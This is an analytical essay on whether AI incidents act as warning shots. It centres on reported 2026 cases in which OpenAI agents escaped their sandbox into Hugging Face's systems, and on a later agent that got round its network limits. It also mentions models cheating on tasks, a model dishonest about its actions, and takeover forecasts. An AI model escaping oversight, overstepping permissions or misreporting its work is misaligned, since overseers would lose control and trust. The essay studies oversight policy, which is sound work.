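| Field | Usual time to respond | Cheapest useful step | Closest AI case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software backdoors | Days to weeks | Return to an older version | Malicious package or stolen key |
| Shuttle launches | Hours | Delay | Restarting a suspended test |
| Aviation near misses | Months or years | Review the route | Repeated escapes from a sandbox |
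| Tornadoes | Minutes | Take shelter | Fast intrusion, seen by the victim |
| School plots | Hours to weeks | Speak to the student | Violent chatbot user |
| Epidemics | Days per doubling | Masks and tests | Self-spreading messages |
| Missile warnings | Minutes | Wait for other sensors | None of the cases so far |

Software security is the closest match. The evidence is digital, so an observer can send an exact copy to someone who doubts it, and the operator can usually undo a mistaken response. The main difference is speed. The attacker behind XZ Utils was patient, while OpenAI's agents moved through Hugging Face's systems in hours. An investigation as careful as Freund's would have been too slow unless somebody had paused the agents first.

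The Challenger decision was more like a choice to launch or restart a test than a response to an attack in progress. No incident was growing that night, and waiting for warmer weather would have removed the danger the engineers feared. An AI company can likewise remove a danger by postponing a test, as long as it uses the delay to fix the problem.

A tornado is as fast as the fastest AI incidents, but nobody can stop it. People in its path can only protect themselves, as can a company under attack from other people's agents. The tornado research is therefore more useful for understanding how victims treat repeated warnings than for deciding when an operator should stop its own system. Responding to a warning about a school plot is more like deciding whether to call the police about a user than deciding whether to pause an agent.

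Epidemics grow as a cascade does, and the gain from acting a week earlier shows how much harm delay does. But officials could not pause the virus without also stopping much of ordinary life, whereas an operator can usually pause its agents with little disruption, as long as they run on computers it controls.

Petrov's case is the most misleading one to copy, because the right response to an alarm depends on whether acting on it can be undone. Petrov was right to distrust a frightening alarm from a new machine when the odds that it was real were even, because believing it could have led to a nuclear strike. When believing an alarm means pausing some agents, the same odds are a very good reason to pause.

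## Whether small incidents lead companies and governments to act

Petrov and the Challenger engineers each had to convince a few superiors. A public incident reaches millions of people at once, so nobody has to pass the warning on, but people still have to agree on what the incident means. So whether it counts as a warning shot, a sign that a much worse incident is possible, depends on how people interpret it as well as on what happened.

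### The dispute over warning shots

Some people expect visible incidents to lead to action. They argue that the danger from AI sounds abstract and that governments seldom act on harms they have not seen, whereas an incident makes the danger concrete and shows worried people that others are worried too. Their main example is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which did no damage but surprised many people. Open letters about AI risk, new government AI safety institutes and changes to the EU's AI Act followed, but no binding international agreement did.

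Some people think warning shots are more likely than early writers on AI risk assumed. Companies replace their models often, so a model that expects to be replaced might try something before it can succeed. Models are also very good at some tasks and poor at others, which makes a visible failure more likely.

Sceptics reply that an incident is a warning shot only if people conclude that it is one. By definition the worst did not happen, so anyone who wasn't already worried can call the incident a bug and point to the repair. One campaigner for a pause in AI development compares a person's understanding to a row of dominoes, which an event can topple only if earlier thinking has set them up. ChatGPT led this campaigner to change careers, but only because of years spent thinking about language and computers. The campaigner also imagines an AI system that kills intensive-care patients. In this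 scenario, one hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update, and most people have stopped following the story by the time investigators find the cause.

Bayes' rule suggests that the sceptics are partly right. Suppose an incident is three times as likely if AI could cause a catastrophe as if it could not. Someone who put the chance that it could at 50% should now put it at 75%, while someone who started at 1% should move to about 3% and may still see no reason to act. If the second person thinks the incident was an ordinary software fault, equally likely whether or not AI could cause a catastrophe, their estimate should not change at all.

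Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares raise a different objection in *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would give no warning shot because it would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop. Any visible disaster would come from a weaker system, and people might draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to create a disease, for example, AI companies might say that the world needed better AI to fight pandemics. They add that people were mostly unconcerned by earlier signs, such as models that cheated on programming tasks, partly because each appeared in the least worrying way possible.

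They wrote this in August 2025. The July attack drew a strong reaction, which counts somewhat against their view. But the attack fits their claim about weaker systems, since the agents did little to hide from people.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the attack, called it a major warning shot and said it might be the last. Cotra thought it was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. In late August, Cotra expected that within six months agents would probably be able to run secretly inside an AI company and stay there. The next serious case might be less clear, because such agents might hide their tracks and a company might play down what it found.

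This forecast is about what agents will be able to do within six months, or by around the end of February 2027. It does not predict a takeover in that time. July's escape was not the last public incident, since OpenAI disclosed another in September. But September's was far smaller, and Cotra was talking about incidents as clear as July's.

Others think politicians will act without a disaster once they understand that AI threatens their own lives. They point out that governments grasped the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one. That is true, but several of those governments then tried to build the weapons.

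### Eight conditions for a warning shot that works

Researchers who want an immediate halt to frontier AI development have published a test with eight conditions and used it to grade possible events, such as AI-caused pandemics and attacks on infrastructure. They concluded that there may never be a warning shot that brings an adequate response. The grades below show how well the July attack meets the same conditions.

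| Condition | What it requires | The July attack |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible | Pass, since it happened |
| Timely | Prevention is still possible | Uncertain |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Uncertain |
| Sudden | People experience it as a single moment | Pass |
| Unexpected | Observers have to revise their beliefs | Pass |
| Attribution | People see AI as the cause | Pass |
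| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Uncertain |
| Response available | A workable policy already has advocates | Pass for narrow measures, uncertain for a halt |

The attack's strongest point as a warning is that it was quickly attributed to AI. OpenAI named its own models within days, whereas scientists might argue for years about whether AI had played a part in a pandemic. The attack also surprised experts. Cotra, for example, had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately, but about 1,200 were working together.

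The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident made less of an impression on the public. Sam Altman called it "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally" (quoted in Branch, 2026, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*). But it didn't disrupt daily life as the 2021 attack on the company that runs the Colonial Pipeline did, when Americans queued for petrol. Hackers did more technically impressive damage in 2015, when they cut the power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, yet few people outside the security profession remember it.

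The backlash condition reflects what the test's designers want. Someone who wanted safer testing rather than a halt could drop the condition and give the attack a better grade. OpenAI responded partly by using more AI, which is a sign of weak backlash by the test's standard. It did so because it expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models.

An incident with an independent 80% chance of meeting each of the eight conditions would have only a 17% chance of meeting them all. But the test is supported by argument and examples, not by a check of whether past incidents that led to action met all eight. Two of the conditions also tend to conflict, because the people who have a policy ready are usually those least surprised by the event.

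### What earlier disasters changed

A historical comparison of warning shots examined when they lead to international agreements. The cases were selected because they were well documented, had a clear beginning and end, came up often in discussions of AI governance, and differed in how much cooperation followed.

| Case | What helped or hindered agreement | International result |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Very little radiation escaped, and the United States could fix its own rules | No treaty |
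| Chernobyl, 1986 | Fallout crossed borders, and a trusted international agency already existed | Two binding conventions within five months |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | A UN body was ready, and a major manufacturer had profitable substitutes | Montreal Protocol in 1987 |
| COVID-19 | Countries disputed its origin and put their own needs first | A 2025 agreement without the United States or direct means of enforcement |

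In the comparison, five conditions seemed to help: existing institutions, a clear cause, harm across borders, aligned political interests and a ready-to-use solution. At the time of Chernobyl, for example, the International Atomic Energy Agency already had nuclear experts and lawyers who could draft treaties, and the Soviet Union was a member. The ozone treaty came two years after the hole was discovered, but scientists had suggested the danger in 1974, and more than a decade of work preceded the discovery.

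Four cases are too few to establish this, just as four warnings were too few to establish the role of evidence, authority and a response that demanded little. With five conditions, there is a 28% chance that at least one would match all four outcomes by luck. "Aligned political interests" is also hard to tell apart from the agreement it is meant to explain. Chernobyl was a far worse accident than Three Mile Island, so severity alone could account for the difference between their outcomes. A fifth case mentioned in the comparison, the 2011 Fukushima accident, is harder to explain. It received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, and the same agency was available, but it led only to a non-binding plan.

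Whether a small incident led to action also depends on what counts as action. Three Mile Island produced no treaty, but American regulators reformed operator training and emergency planning. Within nine months, the American nuclear industry set up its own body to inspect plants and compare their performance. After Chernobyl, nuclear operators used that body as a model for an international association. A fairly small accident can therefore shape the response to a much larger one later.

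AI may be at a similar stage. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. AI has no equivalent of the atomic energy agency. If the comparison is right, the July attack was more likely to change companies and national rules than to produce a treaty, and so far that is roughly what has happened.

COVID-19 also shows that people may not take an obvious precaution even after a huge shock. Yudkowsky and Soares note that many scientists thought the virus might have leaked from a laboratory, yet research that makes viruses more dangerous continued largely unrestricted. They contrast this with the September 11 attacks, which American officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government used as a reason to do so, although that government was largely unrelated to the attacks. In both cases, what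 people already wanted seems to have mattered more than the shock.

### What followed the July attack

| Response | Status in early December 2026 | Connection with the July attack |
|---|---|---|
| Halt to OpenAI research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Took effect at once, then lifted case by case | Direct |
| Two-week training pause announced on 18 August | Completed | One of two stated causes |
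| September pause of OpenAI's most capable models | Ended on 1 October | Triggered by a new escape |
| No live internet access in frontier training | In force, according to OpenAI | Followed the July and September escapes |
| Control Room, a central system for stopping jobs | In use for research | Part of wider changes since July |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed | Sponsors cited the attack |
| Ban on superintelligent AI | Proposed | One of several concerns |
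| EU investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic | Planned but not announced | Based on both companies' incidents |

The clearest effect of the incident is the first halt. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped the riskiest runs and then decided, one workload at a time, which could safely resume.

The two-week pause is harder to attribute to the July attack. It covered reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good results, on the latest models that OpenAI meant to release. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI cites both the attack and early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model that was not involved in the attack, might be dangerously good at hacking. Its policy already required a pause in development if a model reached that level of hacking ability, so some delay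 to Astra would probably have happened without the attack. OpenAI also told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

The attack probably had more influence on what OpenAI monitors. Before July the company focused on the runs it considered most dangerous and did not cover all training and other runs in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and all tests with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This adds roughly 20% to the computation the monitored models need, and a company rarely accepts that much extra computation for appearances alone.

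### The September escape as a test of the new rules

On 20 September an agent meant to search offline got round its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. It asked the chatbot a simple question about France, then sent 18 more requests for help with its task. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that the automatic stop failed and that staff ended the run two and a half hours after receiving the alert. On 19 July staff had taken about five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. The September response was faster, but it still took five times the 30 minutes that OpenAI's August rules allow staff to rule out a false alarm.

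OpenAI's next actions are better evidence of change. In July, after agents had taken over a shared service, it resumed its tests within two days. In September, after a much smaller escape, it paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October, and had other agents search for more weaknesses. The company reacted much more strongly to a weaker warning sign, though this is only one pair of decisions and the models had become more capable in the meantime.

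After the July attack, however, OpenAI only reduced the connections between its research systems and the internet, keeping some for purposes such as logging and authentication. When its agents tested these services, they found flaws in almost every one that gave limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. It took a second escape, or at least this search for flaws, for OpenAI to decide to train its frontier models with no live internet access.

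In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system for stopping research jobs. Each job needs an identification number, and the software that runs the models checks that the number is still authorised before producing more output. Jobs that use agents must also have an approved safety case, which is a written argument, with evidence, that the work is safe. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that Control Room can cut off a job within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. The 35 seconds start when a person or monitoring system gives that instruction, so Control Room will save little time if staff take two hours to decide. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not published how often it uses the system or how many stops were false alarms.

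OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found that the model was not always honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. thezvi reports that Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, so the July attack may not have prompted it. GPT-6 Astra had been released less than a month earlier, so the August measures delayed that model's release but didn't prevent it.

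### Bills in Congress and inquiries in Europe

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The bill would require large developers to be able to shut their systems down and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so in an emergency. A company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. Other events also contributed to the bill. FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* reports that Lieu's press release also cited the government's use of export controls over security concerns about Anthropic's models.

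The bill might have made little difference in July. OpenAI could already stop its agents, but its staff either did not notice what the agents were doing or did not decide to stop them. The bill would give companies 15 days to report an incident, and OpenAI went public a day after finding the stolen credentials. According to HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach*, the bill covers companies that offer their technology to others, so it may not apply to an unreleased research model like the one that carried out most of the attack. The emergency power could still matter if a company refused to stop.

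Other politicians used the attack to support proposals they already had. Representative Lori Trahan urged Congress to pass the FRONTIER Act, an oversight bill, after Anthropic disclosed its own incidents. Her co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, cited the July attack as a reason to give more resources to the federal centre that tests AI models. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligent AI and pausing advanced development until a regulator set safety rules. AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that an Anthropic researcher had resigned that week over safety, so the July attack was not the only pressure on Congress.

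None of these bills appears to have become law. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation in September and held a hearing on September 30, but Altman declined to attend. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that senators disagreed about whether slowing AI would give China the lead. The day before the hearing, a legal advocacy group sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law to stop its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI says the lawsuit has no merit.

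The EU already had a law it could use, the AI Act. The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic two requests for information each and received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations that month or in January, but the Commission's spokesperson confirmed only the requests. It is unclear whether the Act covers models in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said it would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Companies may challenge that reading in court.

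The attack seems to have given the Commission a reason to use powers it already had, much as Chernobyl did for the atomic energy agency. So far it has changed the agenda in Congress more than the law. It may be too soon to judge after less than five months, since the treaty work that followed COVID-19 took over three years.

### Spending credibility on weak signs

Some people who take AI risk seriously worry about calling too many events warning shots. They argue that the AI safety movement can make only so many alarming claims before others stop listening. Some also suspect that researchers at AI companies have exaggerated signs of misalignment, perhaps without meaning to, because they believe the danger is great and want others to be careful.

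The worry makes sense even if every reported incident is real. Suppose a group calls 90% of the incidents that point to a serious danger "warning shots", and 10% of those that don't. When the group uses the term, the odds that the incident points to a serious danger rise ninefold. If it starts using the term for 60% of the incidents that don't, the odds rise by only half. The tornado research suggests that people do not always ignore warnings after false alarms, but they would be right to give this group's warnings less weight.

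The risk is greater for interpretations than for facts. Outsiders can check how many agents took part in the July attack and how many servers they entered, but nobody can measure whether the attack was more than halfway to a takeover. If nothing worse happens for several years, people may remember that claim and forget the facts. Cotra's forecast about agents' abilities is easier to check, because researchers could test some of those abilities by the end of February.

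Keeping quiet until the evidence is overwhelming is risky too. If Cotra or Yudkowsky and Soares are right, clearer evidence may come too late or not at all. A company can also lose credibility by playing down an incident, as Anthropic found when it had to revise its first account of Claude's break-ins.

One way to limit both problems is to use the ladder of responses to scale public demands. A single unexplained escape justifies asking a company to pause one test and publish what happened, but asking governments to halt a whole industry also requires some reason to think that narrower measures would fail. It would also help if people said in advance which events would make them more or less worried, because a group that had published such a list in June would have been easier to believe in July.
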